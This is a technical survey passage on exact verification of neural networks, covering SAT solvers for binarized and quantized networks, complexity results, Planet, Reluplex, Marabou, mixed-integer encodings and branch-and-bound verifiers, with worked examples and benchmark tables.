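*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changes both the solver and the networks. Its solver, MiniSatCS, extends the small open-source solver MiniSat to handle cardinality constraints directly. It stores each neuron as a single constraint and keeps running counts of that constraint's true and false literals. In the neuron above, if y is true and x₁ is false, the solver can tell from these counts that both remaining literals must be true, so it sets x₂ to true and x₃ to false.

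The six clauses would have forced the same values, but with counting the solver no longer has to store and scan thousands of clauses per neuron. To learn from conflicts, it still needs a reason for each forced value, which it can derive from the count. For x₂ the reason is (¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂), one of the six clauses. The solver thus produces clauses from the direct encoding only when it needs them. This resembles DPLL(T), with counting as the theory and explanations that take almost no computation.

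Jia and Rinard report that native constraints made verification over a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver. They turned off the standard SAT heuristic of giving a variable the value it last had, because random values worked better on these networks.

### Training networks for the solver

The changes to training made an even larger difference. Setting weights to zero shortens the constraints, and the usual method zeroes every weight below a certain size. Jia and Rinard noticed that this left the first layers dense. In a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position of the image, only 16% of the first layer's weights were zero. Their alternative, BinMask, trains a separate number for each weight that determines whether the weight is zero. It raised the first layer's share of zero weights to 91%, while the share across the whole network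 rose only from 81% to 84% and accuracy on MNIST fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%. With the same solver, the mean solving time over 40 images dropped from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

Their second change penalises large thresholds during training. Small thresholds help because a solver can settle a neuron with a threshold of 3 once three of its literals are true, while one that needs 50 true literals out of 100 stays undecided for most of the search. In a larger MNIST network, the penalty lowered the average threshold from 148 to about 3 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.009, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.0%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 38.8%, although the network resisted a standard attack on 26% of images, up from 15%.

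Jia and Rinard then compared their binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, using figures that Xiao and colleagues had published for a mixed-integer verifier. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. The results for the larger architecture are:

| Data and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean time per image | Timeouts |
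|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | binarized | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 0% |
| | real-valued | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | binarized | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 0% |
| | real-valued | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s | 24.1% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | binarized | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 0% |
| | real-valued | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s | 9.6% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | binarized | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 0% |
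| | real-valued | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s | 5.4% |

The speed-up is over a thousandfold in every row. The two sets of timings probably come from different machines, but that could explain only a small part of it. Part of the speed-up comes from setting up the problem faster. In the second row, all but 0.27 of the 157 seconds went into building the mixed-integer program, mainly computing bounds for the neurons, whereas the SAT encoding takes only one pass through the weights.

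Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy comparable in most cases, which seems generous. The binarized network is ahead in two of four comparisons, and in both, the real-valued verifier's timeouts could account for the whole difference. On CIFAR10 with the smaller change, the binarized network is 11 points behind. In return, its verifier's answer holds for the network as it actually runs, because counting ±1s involves no rounding. This looks like a good trade for handwritten digits but a poor one for photographs, where the binarized network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

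### Checkable proofs

Users must trust an answer of "unsatisfiable" unless the solver also supplies a proof. SAT solvers have long written proofs that independent programs can check. Native cardinality constraints make these proofs harder to produce, because the standard proof format has no rule for deriving a clause from the cardinality constraint that encodes a neuron.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, add this rule. Their solver extends CryptoMiniSat, an established SAT solver, with native neuron constraints. Whenever conflict analysis uses a clause that comes from a neuron, the solver records the clause and the neuron in the proof. The checker then only has to confirm by counting that the clause follows, and the team has formally verified the checker itself down to machine code. (For ReLU networks, a proof also has to cover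 linear arithmetic.)

The evaluation used 125 robustness questions with the answer "unsatisfiable" and gave each tool up to 500 seconds. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that works on plain clauses, solved 77, and its checker confirmed all 77 proofs. RoundingSat, which reasons with linear inequalities over Boolean variables, solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time. The new solver solved all 125, and its checker confirmed 124. When not producing proofs, the new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS.

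During development, the checking exposed a bug in the new solver. The solver sometimes negated a constraint's literals without updating the lists it used to track them, and so forced wrong values. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find by conventional testing.

A purely Boolean encoding also makes it possible to count counterexamples, not just look for one. This matters because most networks have some. In the full benchmark of 960 questions, all but the 125 above had a counterexample. The counter adds random constraints that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half, until few enough remain to list. If 50 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. Yang and colleagues obtained certified estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, whereas the earlier clause-based method produced them for 41.

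### More than one bit

Binarized networks are uncommon in practice. Quantized networks, which store weights and activations as integers of perhaps 4 to 8 bits, are much more widely used. A SAT solver can handle them in principle because their computations are also finite, but multiplication is harder to encode. Multiplying by −1 only negates a literal, whereas multiplying two 6-bit numbers gives a 12-bit result. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), adding n products of k-bit numbers without overflow takes 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. For a 6-bit neuron connected to every pixel of an MNIST image, that is 23 bits, and the formula has to encode 784 multiplications and the carries of all the additions.

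Linear programming doesn't help much either, because rounding turns the activation function into a step function, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. An earlier bit-level encoding, solved with CaDiCaL, settled 93% of the images when pixels could change by one level, but only 20% at two levels and 2% at three. Their improved encoding settled 100%, 95% and 74%. Most of the gain came from a simple form of bound propagation outside the SAT solver, which computed an interval for every neuron in advance and deleted cases of the activation function that could not occur. Without this simplification, the number of images settled across all settings fell from 318 to 88. Leaving out the shorter bit widths or the removal of redundant multiplications lowered the total by only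 two or three.

### Where PSPACE-hardness comes from

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantized networks can be harder than NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. The theorem says that verification is PSPACE-hard under two conditions:

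- The bit width is a separate part of the input, written in binary. A width of a billion bits then takes only 30 digits to write down.
- The output property is a bit-vector formula, which may apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits, position by position, and test whether two strings are equal.

No condition on the network's inputs is necessary. The proof starts from Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there is", such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that exactly one of them is true". It represents each variable as a string of two bits, one for each possible value of x₁. The proof fixes the string for x₁ at 01 and leaves the string for x₂ free. Applying the formula at each position must give 11, which x₂ = 10 achieves. With 30 "for all" variables the strings have 2³⁰ bits, so a single network input can hold a choice for every combination of their values, and one short bit-vector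 formula checks all these choices at once.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the result needs both conditions. If the network's weights are already stored at the given width, verification is NP-complete even with bit-vector properties, because an input is then no longer than the network's description and can serve as a short certificate. If the width is separate but the properties are linear inequalities, verification is also NP-complete. With both conditions, it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a fixed number of bits. The exact complexity for general floating-point numbers is open.

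Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantized networks, whereas Alsmann and colleagues, in their introduction, attribute it to the richer property language. Neither explanation is enough alone, since bit-vector properties add no hardness once the network is stored at its final width.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the theorem partly explains why verifiers for quantized networks lag behind those for real-valued ones. This is doubtful for the networks people use, because an 8-bit network on a chip stores its weights in 8 bits, so verifying it is in NP. The size of the arithmetic circuits is a more likely reason for the lag.

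## Planet and Reluplex: the first solvers built on SAT ideas

Boolean clauses can describe a network's arithmetic only if the numbers are very small. For ordinary ReLU networks, DPLL(T) avoids this limit by leaving the arithmetic to a linear-programming routine. General-purpose solvers of this kind, called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, were mature by 2017 but did badly on ReLU networks. Two specialised verifiers from that year, Planet and Reluplex, changed the method in opposite ways.

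### Why general solvers got stuck

Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi on two ACAS Xu networks. They posed eight simple questions about whether some output could reach a given value, and the answer to each was yes. With four hours per question, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three.

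The SMT solvers received each ReLU as an if-then-else statement. No clause connects two neurons, so only the arithmetic solver can reject a pattern of phases, and it receives constraints only for phases that the SAT solver has already decided. Until the SAT solver decides a neuron's phase, no constraint relates the neuron's output to its input. In the network that computes a maximum, y is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ for inputs between 0 and 1. While the first neuron is undecided, the linear program allows y = 1000. A single undecided neuron in the last hidden layer can have the same effect in a large network, so the solver may have to decide nearly every phase before it can reject anything.

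Katz and colleagues also blame exact arithmetic. SMT solvers usually calculate with fractions to avoid rounding errors, and this is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, behaved differently. Its logs show that it took one second whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not. The encoding probably contributed to this, because it switches each phase on and off with a very large constant M. If M is a million and the phase variables may take the value ½, a neuron with input 0 can output anything up to 500,000. The tight-bound encoding described earlier for the maximum network allows at most ½. Gurobi's result is therefore weak evidence about how integer programming performs with good bounds.

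### Planet: a linear program for the whole network

Planet is the work of Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Its main idea is to constrain the undecided neurons as well. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. In the maximum network, z lies between −1 and 1, so the third inequality is r ≤ (z + 1)/2, and y can't exceed 1.5, the same limit as in the relaxed integer program. Planet could therefore prove a property such as y < 1.6 without deciding any phase.

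Planet adds such triangles for all unstable neurons before the search begins, which gives a linear approximation of the whole network. Tighter limits l and u give smaller triangles. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet gets its first limits from interval arithmetic. Linear programs can then improve them one layer at a time, since the triangles for one layer also restrict the inputs to the next.

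The search runs on the SAT solver MiniSat, with one Boolean variable per neuron. GLPK, an open-source linear-programming solver, checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the approximation and the negated property.

After a decision, Planet also looks for other phases that must follow. Take two neurons,

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − 2a),

with x between −1 and 1. Both are unstable at first. If the solver makes a inactive, then a = 0 and the input of b is 1, so b must be active. If it makes b inactive instead, a must be at least ½ and is therefore active. This has the same effect as unit propagation on a clause saying that a or b is active, although the formula contains no such clause.

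### What a conflict clause costs

When the linear program has no solution, Planet has to identify which phases cause this, because a clause negating every phase fixed so far would be long and would barely narrow the search.

Ehlers finds shorter clauses by elastic filtering, a method from linear programming. Each phase constraint gets a slack variable, the amount by which a solution may violate it, and a new linear program minimises the total slack. There was no solution without slack, so at least one constraint must be violated. The method removes the slack from a violated constraint and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution is left. Together, the constraints without slack now contradict the rest of the problem, and negating their phases gives the clause. It is not always the shortest possible clause, but it can be far shorter than one built from the full list of phase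 constraints.

This method can take five linear programs to find a clause with four phases, in addition to the one that revealed the conflict. Planet already spends most of its running time on linear programs, so each additional one matters. A learned clause is worth learning only if it later saves the solver more linear programs than it took to find. Planet keeps its clauses across restarts, which gives them more chances to save linear programs.

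Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, also criticise earlier work on conflict clauses for repeatedly calling a linear-programming solver. Their verifier instead identifies the phases responsible for a conflict from the proof that the linear program has no solution.

Planet has two other weaknesses, according to Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. It has no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split on, and it reports a counterexample only once it has a complete assignment of phases. The second weakness can delay the answer on satisfiable problems, because the input in a linear program's solution may already be a counterexample. Running the network on that input to check takes almost no time compared with continuing the search.

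### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable and corrects values that violate their limits. Each equation defines one variable, called basic, in terms of others. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly, which also changes the basic variables that depend on it. To change a basic variable directly, it first rewrites the equation so that another variable becomes basic, which is called pivoting. If a basic variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can change in the direction needed to correct it without violating its own limits, the problem has no solution.

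Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, r₁ = ReLU(z₁), r₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = r₁ + r₂.

Can y lie between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and makes one correction at a time.

| Correction | x | z₁ | r₁ | z₂ | r₂ | y | Still wrong |
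|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ r₁ + r₂ |
| raise r₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r₁ ≠ ReLU(z₁) |
| raise z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ ≠ x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ ≠ −x |
| lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex has found it without splitting on either neuron. (In the actual algorithm, auxiliary variables absorb the mismatch in each equation until it is corrected.)

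Repairing one ReLU may break another, and repairing that one may break the first again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that worked well in tests. If the property holds but the linear constraints alone have a solution, repairs alone cannot prove the property, so Reluplex has to split or find tighter limits.

Reluplex looks for tighter bounds on variables throughout the search. In any equation, the bounds on the other variables imply bounds on the basic variable, and if a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, its phase is fixed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, or some 30 of the 300 in an ACAS Xu network, was often enough for the tighter bounds to fix all the rest.

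Tightening matters more in Reluplex because its relaxation is looser than Planet's. As Bunel and colleagues explain, Reluplex limits the output of an undecided neuron only by r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u. In the maximum network, these constraints allow y = 2, whereas Planet's triangle limits y to 1.5.

Reluplex splits cases using a scheme called splitting on demand, which Clark Barrett and others introduced for SMT solvers in 2006. In ordinary DPLL(T), the formula contains every case distinction from the start. With splitting on demand, the theory solver introduces case distinctions during the search, and the SAT engine manages the resulting branches. A neuron that Reluplex settles by repairs or tighter limits therefore never becomes a Boolean choice.

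### The ACAS Xu experiment

Reluplex solved all eight questions that the general solvers had failed to solve, seven of them in at most nine seconds each and the other in 93 seconds. All eight had solutions, though, which repairs are well suited to finding. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which gave it an advantage over the SMT solvers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from delayed splitting.

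The harder test was to prove properties of the networks. Engineers had developed them as a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB, whose size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks together occupy less than 3 MB. Each network's five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score is the network's advice. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives the average time and number of splits per network, calculated from their totals.

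| Property | Outcome | Average time | Average splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours (without timeouts) | 37,000 |
| 2. Same kind of situation: "clear" is never the worst option | fails for 35 | 39 minutes | 8,100 |
| | holds for 1 | 8 minutes | 88,000 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | holds for 42 | 11 minutes | 1,200 |
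| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | holds for 42 | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | holds for 1 | 5.4 hours | 59,000 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | holds for 1 | 50 hours | 548,000 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout for 1 | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | fails for 1 | 11 hours | 117,000 |
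| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | holds for 1 | 28 hours | 227,000 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | holds for 1 | 5.5 hours | 89,000 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, and it confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

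Half a million splits is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but the times vary widely between properties, probably in large part because the input regions differ in size. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable. Property 4 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, while property 6 covers 12,000 to 62,000 feet and most directions. A second experiment varied the size directly by testing whether small changes around a given input could alter the network's advice. For one input, Reluplex proved that they could not, taking 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by 0.1.

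These proofs depend on floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed no more than two recomputations. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee they are correct.

### How much of SAT solving each verifier kept

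Planet still used the SAT solver to direct the search and added a better theory solver. Reluplex uses the arithmetic to determine which neurons need a split, and uses a simple SMT core only for bookkeeping. This avoids many splits, but the Boolean side has much less to learn from.

Reluplex analyses conflicts and uses backjumping to undo several splits at once. But Katz and colleagues do not describe storing the cause of a conflict as a clause for use elsewhere in the search. They list more advanced conflict analysis as future work.

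Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), who introduced the verifier NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, consider this a serious loss. They argue that Planet and Reluplex both moved the case distinctions into the theory solver, and so gave up clause learning, restarts and theory propagation (inferring Boolean values from the arithmetic). In their view, splitting on demand works to an extent but does not scale to large networks.

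The criticism of Reluplex is fair on learned clauses and restarts. It is less convincing on propagation, since Reluplex fixes phases whenever its bounds allow, which eliminated most ReLUs in many runs. The criticism does not apply to Planet, which learns clauses, keeps them across restarts and infers phases from other phases. Bunel and colleagues also report that both verifiers use conflict analysis to exclude combinations of splits. Planet was more likely held back by the time it spent solving linear programs than by a lack of SAT techniques.

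The developers of Reluplex do not seem to have replied directly, but two of them, Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, co-wrote *PICID*, which adds clause learning to Reluplex's successor, Marabou. In that paper, Isac and colleagues come close to conceding the point about learned clauses when they argue that most current verifiers either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so strictly that little information passes between them.

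### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou (2019) keeps the basic design of Reluplex (a simplex core, temporary violations and splits on demand) but also handles piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU, such as max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values.

Marabou's other additions mostly reduce the number of case splits or distribute them. Symbolic bound tightening, a refined form of bound propagation, finds narrower limits than plain intervals. A parallel mode called split and conquer divides a hard question into simpler ones and gives them to separate workers. Marabou can also record a proof of unsatisfiability as a tree of case splits with a linear-programming certificate at each leaf. In 2023, Duong and colleagues called Marabou the best existing verifier based on DPLL, but noted that it still did not use clause learning.

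## Branch and bound and mixed-integer programming in verifiers

Planet and Reluplex both search a tree of ReLU phases and close a branch when a linear program has no solution. Integer-programming solvers have long searched similar trees by branch and bound. These trees closely resemble DPLL's, but branch and bound comes from operations research, as does mixed-integer programming. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* traces the method to a 1960 paper by Ailsa Land and Alison Doig on optimisation with whole-number variables. SAT researchers have put much of their effort into learning from failed branches, and operations researchers into bounds that close branches early.

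### Branch and bound next to DPLL

Branch and bound minimises a function. To use it for verification, one adds the property to the network as extra layers with a single output f, which is positive exactly when the input satisfies the property. For the property r₁ > r₂, f is r₁ − r₂. An "or" between two conditions becomes the maximum of two values, which ReLUs can compute.

| Step | DPLL | Branch and bound |
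|---|---|---|
| Splitting | set a variable to true or false | fix a ReLU's phase, or halve the range of an input |
| Deduction | unit propagation forces further values | a relaxation gives a lower bound on f |
| Closing a branch | some clause is false | the lower bound is above 0 |
| Next branch | the latest decision with an untried value | any open subproblem, often the one with the lowest bound |
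| After a failed branch | plain DPLL keeps nothing, CDCL keeps a learned clause | the basic method keeps only the best solution so far |

Unit propagation in a SAT solver either finds a contradiction or doesn't, but a verifier's numerical bound also indicates how far a branch is from closing. A subproblem with a bound of −0.1 probably needs little more work, while one with a bound of −50 may need a great deal. The verifier can use the bounds to choose its next subproblem and its next split. A SAT solver has no comparable measure and relies on indirect signs, such as which variables appeared in recent conflicts.

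Branch and bound in ordinary optimisation uses the best solution found so far to discard subproblems that cannot improve on it. This doesn't help in verification, because the threshold is 0 from the start and the search ends at the first input for which f is negative. Basic branch and bound therefore shares plain DPLL's weakness of keeping no record of why a branch closed.

### From a 0/1 variable to a triangle

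Let z be the input of an unstable neuron, with limits l < 0 and u > 0, and let y be its output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the neuron with a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

d = 1 forces y = z and d = 0 forces y = 0, as in the maximum network, where l = −1 and u = 1.

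The relaxation lets d take any value from 0 to 1. The output can then be as large as the smaller of u·d and z − l(1 − d). As d grows, the first expression rises and the second falls, so the best choice is where they are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this is exactly the triangle that Planet uses.

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 2, the two upper limits are y ≤ 2d and y ≤ z + 1 − d. They meet at d = (z + 1)/3, so y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. The triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Its largest error is at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the relaxed one may output ⅔. Splitting on the neuron removes this error.

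In general, the error at z = 0 is −lu/(u − l), so it grows in proportion to the limits and reaches 6⅔ when l = −10 and u = 20. Some earlier encodings replaced the limits with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For the neuron above, M is 2, which raises the error from ⅔ to 1.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation that uses only the range of z. But z is a weighted sum, and a relaxation that uses its separate terms can be tighter. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, z is 0 and the triangle allows any output y from 0 to 1. A tighter convex relaxation can require y = 0 there, because that point is a corner of the input square and so is not an average of other allowed inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives a formulation with such a relaxation for a single ReLU. It needs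 only one 0/1 variable but exponentially many inequalities.

### What tight limits save

MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, tightens the limits l and u before it starts to search. It first computes them by interval arithmetic, which is fast. If these limits fix a neuron's phase, it stops there, because tighter ones would not change the neuron's encoding. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the upper limit and, if that is still positive, another for the lower limit. The first layer never needs linear programs, because its inputs vary independently, which makes the intervals exact. MIPVerify also drops any label whose score can never be the highest.

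Tjeng and colleagues switched off these features one at a time on a small convolutional network for MNIST, trained to resist changes to the image. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The full verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, almost all of it spent computing limits. It explored an average of 1.9 search-tree nodes, with a median of zero. Skipping interval arithmetic and going straight to linear programs left the tree the same size but raised the average time to 7.8 seconds.

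Another test used bounds computed over all possible images instead of only those near the given one. The same bounds then worked for every image, but they were much looser. The average rose to 58 seconds and 650 nodes, not counting the hour spent computing them.

So the integer-programming solver hardly had to search when its bounds were tight. The network probably helped, since robust training tends to leave fewer neurons unstable. MIPVerify was still 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a label, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST network, with a maximum change of 0.1, it found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none.

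*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* confirms the effect on the ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi was much slower there with limits from interval arithmetic than with those from Planet's relaxation, and the symmetric constant M also slowed it down. This supports the suspicion that Gurobi did badly against Reluplex in 2017 partly because of its very large constants. On another benchmark, such constants led to false counterexamples because Gurobi stopped at the first solution it accepted as reaching 0. Making it minimise f instead avoided the problem.

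### Planet and Reluplex as special cases

Bunel and colleagues showed that one can describe Planet and Reluplex as branch and bound by specifying how each chooses a subproblem, splits it and bounds it. Reluplex's repairs, for example, amount to a search for an input with a negative f. The description also makes it possible to replace one component and keep the others. The longer *Branch and Bound* paper tests several such combinations:

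| Method | Splits on | Choice of split | Bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs | the ReLU with the most repairs | looser relaxation than the triangle |
| Planet | ReLUs | no special priority | triangles from before the search |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first unstable ReLU | new triangles for each subproblem, from linear programs |
| BaB | inputs | input with the widest range | same as reluBaB |
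| BaBSB | inputs | best estimated bound | same as reluBaB |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | highest score | new triangles from fast bounds, one linear program for f |

On 188 ACAS Xu problems, Reluplex solved 149 in two hours each, while BaBSB solved 185 within one hour. BaBSB reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. Much of this improvement came from choosing the right input to split. BaB and BaBSB differ only in that choice, and BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems. BaB, which splits on inputs, and reluBaB, which splits on ReLUs, performed similarly, so the type of split made little difference on these networks.

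reluBaB and Planet both use the triangle relaxation and split on ReLUs, but reluBaB recomputes the bounds l and u after every split. This brought its time per subproblem to 1.7 seconds, about a thousand times as long as Planet's, but it solved considerably more problems. Planet solved none of the problems that had a counterexample.

Planet learns clauses and reluBaB does not, so better bounds seem to have helped more on ACAS Xu than clause learning. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds, because Planet and Reluplex used the open-source linear-programming solver GLPK, while the new methods used Gurobi, which may be faster.

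The ranking changed on image networks with 784 inputs. The tests used two convolutional MNIST networks, with 1,226 and 4,804 neurons, and began with problems that Gurobi's mixed-integer solver could solve within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB solved none of them in that time, and BaBSB solved only some. reluBaB spent too long on linear programs, and BaBSB had to compare 784 possible splits at every step. BaBSR, whose bounds are looser but faster to compute, did better than the mixed-integer solver on the larger network. On the smaller one, it did better on easy problems and slightly worse on the hardest.

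### Choosing which neuron to split

BaBSR scores each unstable neuron by how much splitting it should raise the lower bound on f. It carries coefficients backwards from the output, much as training does with gradients. Let c be the estimated amount by which f falls when the neuron's output rises by 1. If c is positive, overestimating the neuron's output lowers the bound, and the triangle allows an overestimate of up to −lu/(u − l) at z = 0. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 2, and with c = 3, this lowers the bound by 3 × ⅔ = 2. A split would remove this reduction. If c is negative, an overestimate doesn't lower the bound, and this part of the score is 0.

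The score also includes the constant b that the network adds to the neuron's input. In the relaxation, c passes backwards through the neuron multiplied by u/(u − l), here ⅔. After a split, the factor is 0 in the inactive half and 1 in the active half. The constant's effect on the bound therefore changes by ⅔cb in the inactive half and by −⅓cb in the active half, and BaBSR takes the smaller value. If b = 0.3, the changes are 0.6 and −0.3, so the neuron's score is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. (The method takes the absolute value of the result.)

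BaBSR computes the scores of all neurons in a single backward pass. This is fast, but each score ignores how a split would change the coefficients and limits of other neurons. *Branch and Bound* suggests that the estimates get worse deep in the tree, which would explain why BaBSR lost its lead on the hardest problems. When all scores are close to zero, BaBSR stops relying on them and may choose at random.

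De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) introduced Filtered Smart Branching in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. The method shortlists neurons using a score that is quick to compute. Before splitting, the verifier uses a fast method to bound f in both halves for each shortlisted neuron, and it chooses the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound.

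Suppose the current bound is −2. Splitting neuron A would give bounds of 1 and −1.9, while splitting neuron B would give −0.8 and −0.7. The method chooses B because splitting A would close one half immediately but leave the other almost as hard as the original problem.

Trying out splits this way is known as strong branching in integer programming. Doing it for thousands of neurons would take too long, so the shortlist is necessary. De Palma and colleagues report much smaller search trees than with earlier heuristics. The strategy also performed about as well as a neural network trained to choose splits, without the long training.

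The SAT heuristic VSIDS uses very little computation for each decision, because a SAT solver can quickly undo a bad one and learn from it. In a verifier without learned clauses, a bad split doubles the remaining work and produces nothing the verifier can reuse, so it is worth spending more time on each choice.

### Bounds without linear programs

The linear programs remained the bottleneck. Each took several seconds on the larger MNIST network, which limited how many subproblems BaBSR could examine per hour. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced nearly all of the linear programs with bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU).

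Their method puts each unstable neuron between two straight lines. The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 2,

αz ≤ y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3.

The verifier can now bound the output by substitution. In the maximum network, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the upper line for the unstable neuron is (z + 1)/2. Putting in z = x₁ − x₂ gives

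y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The linear program gave the same limit. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. At each neuron, the sign of its coefficient determines whether the verifier uses the upper or the lower line.

Every α gives a valid bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. Xu and colleagues adjust all the α values by gradient descent. If l and u are fixed, the best α values give the same bound as the linear program. But the α values in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, which a linear program treats as constants, so the optimised bound can be tighter than the linear program's.

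The team tested the verifier on three CIFAR10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs each, allowing one hour per problem. All versions in the table use BaBSR's scores to choose splits, and the times are averages.

| Version | Base network, easy | Base network, hard | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 522 s | 2,875 s | 3,326 s | 2,855 s |
| Unoptimised bounds, in batches | 587 s | 3,014 s | 3,457 s | 2,999 s |
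| Optimised bounds, one split at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 737 s | 287 s |
| Optimised bounds, in batches | 12 s | 634 s | 375 s | 82 s |

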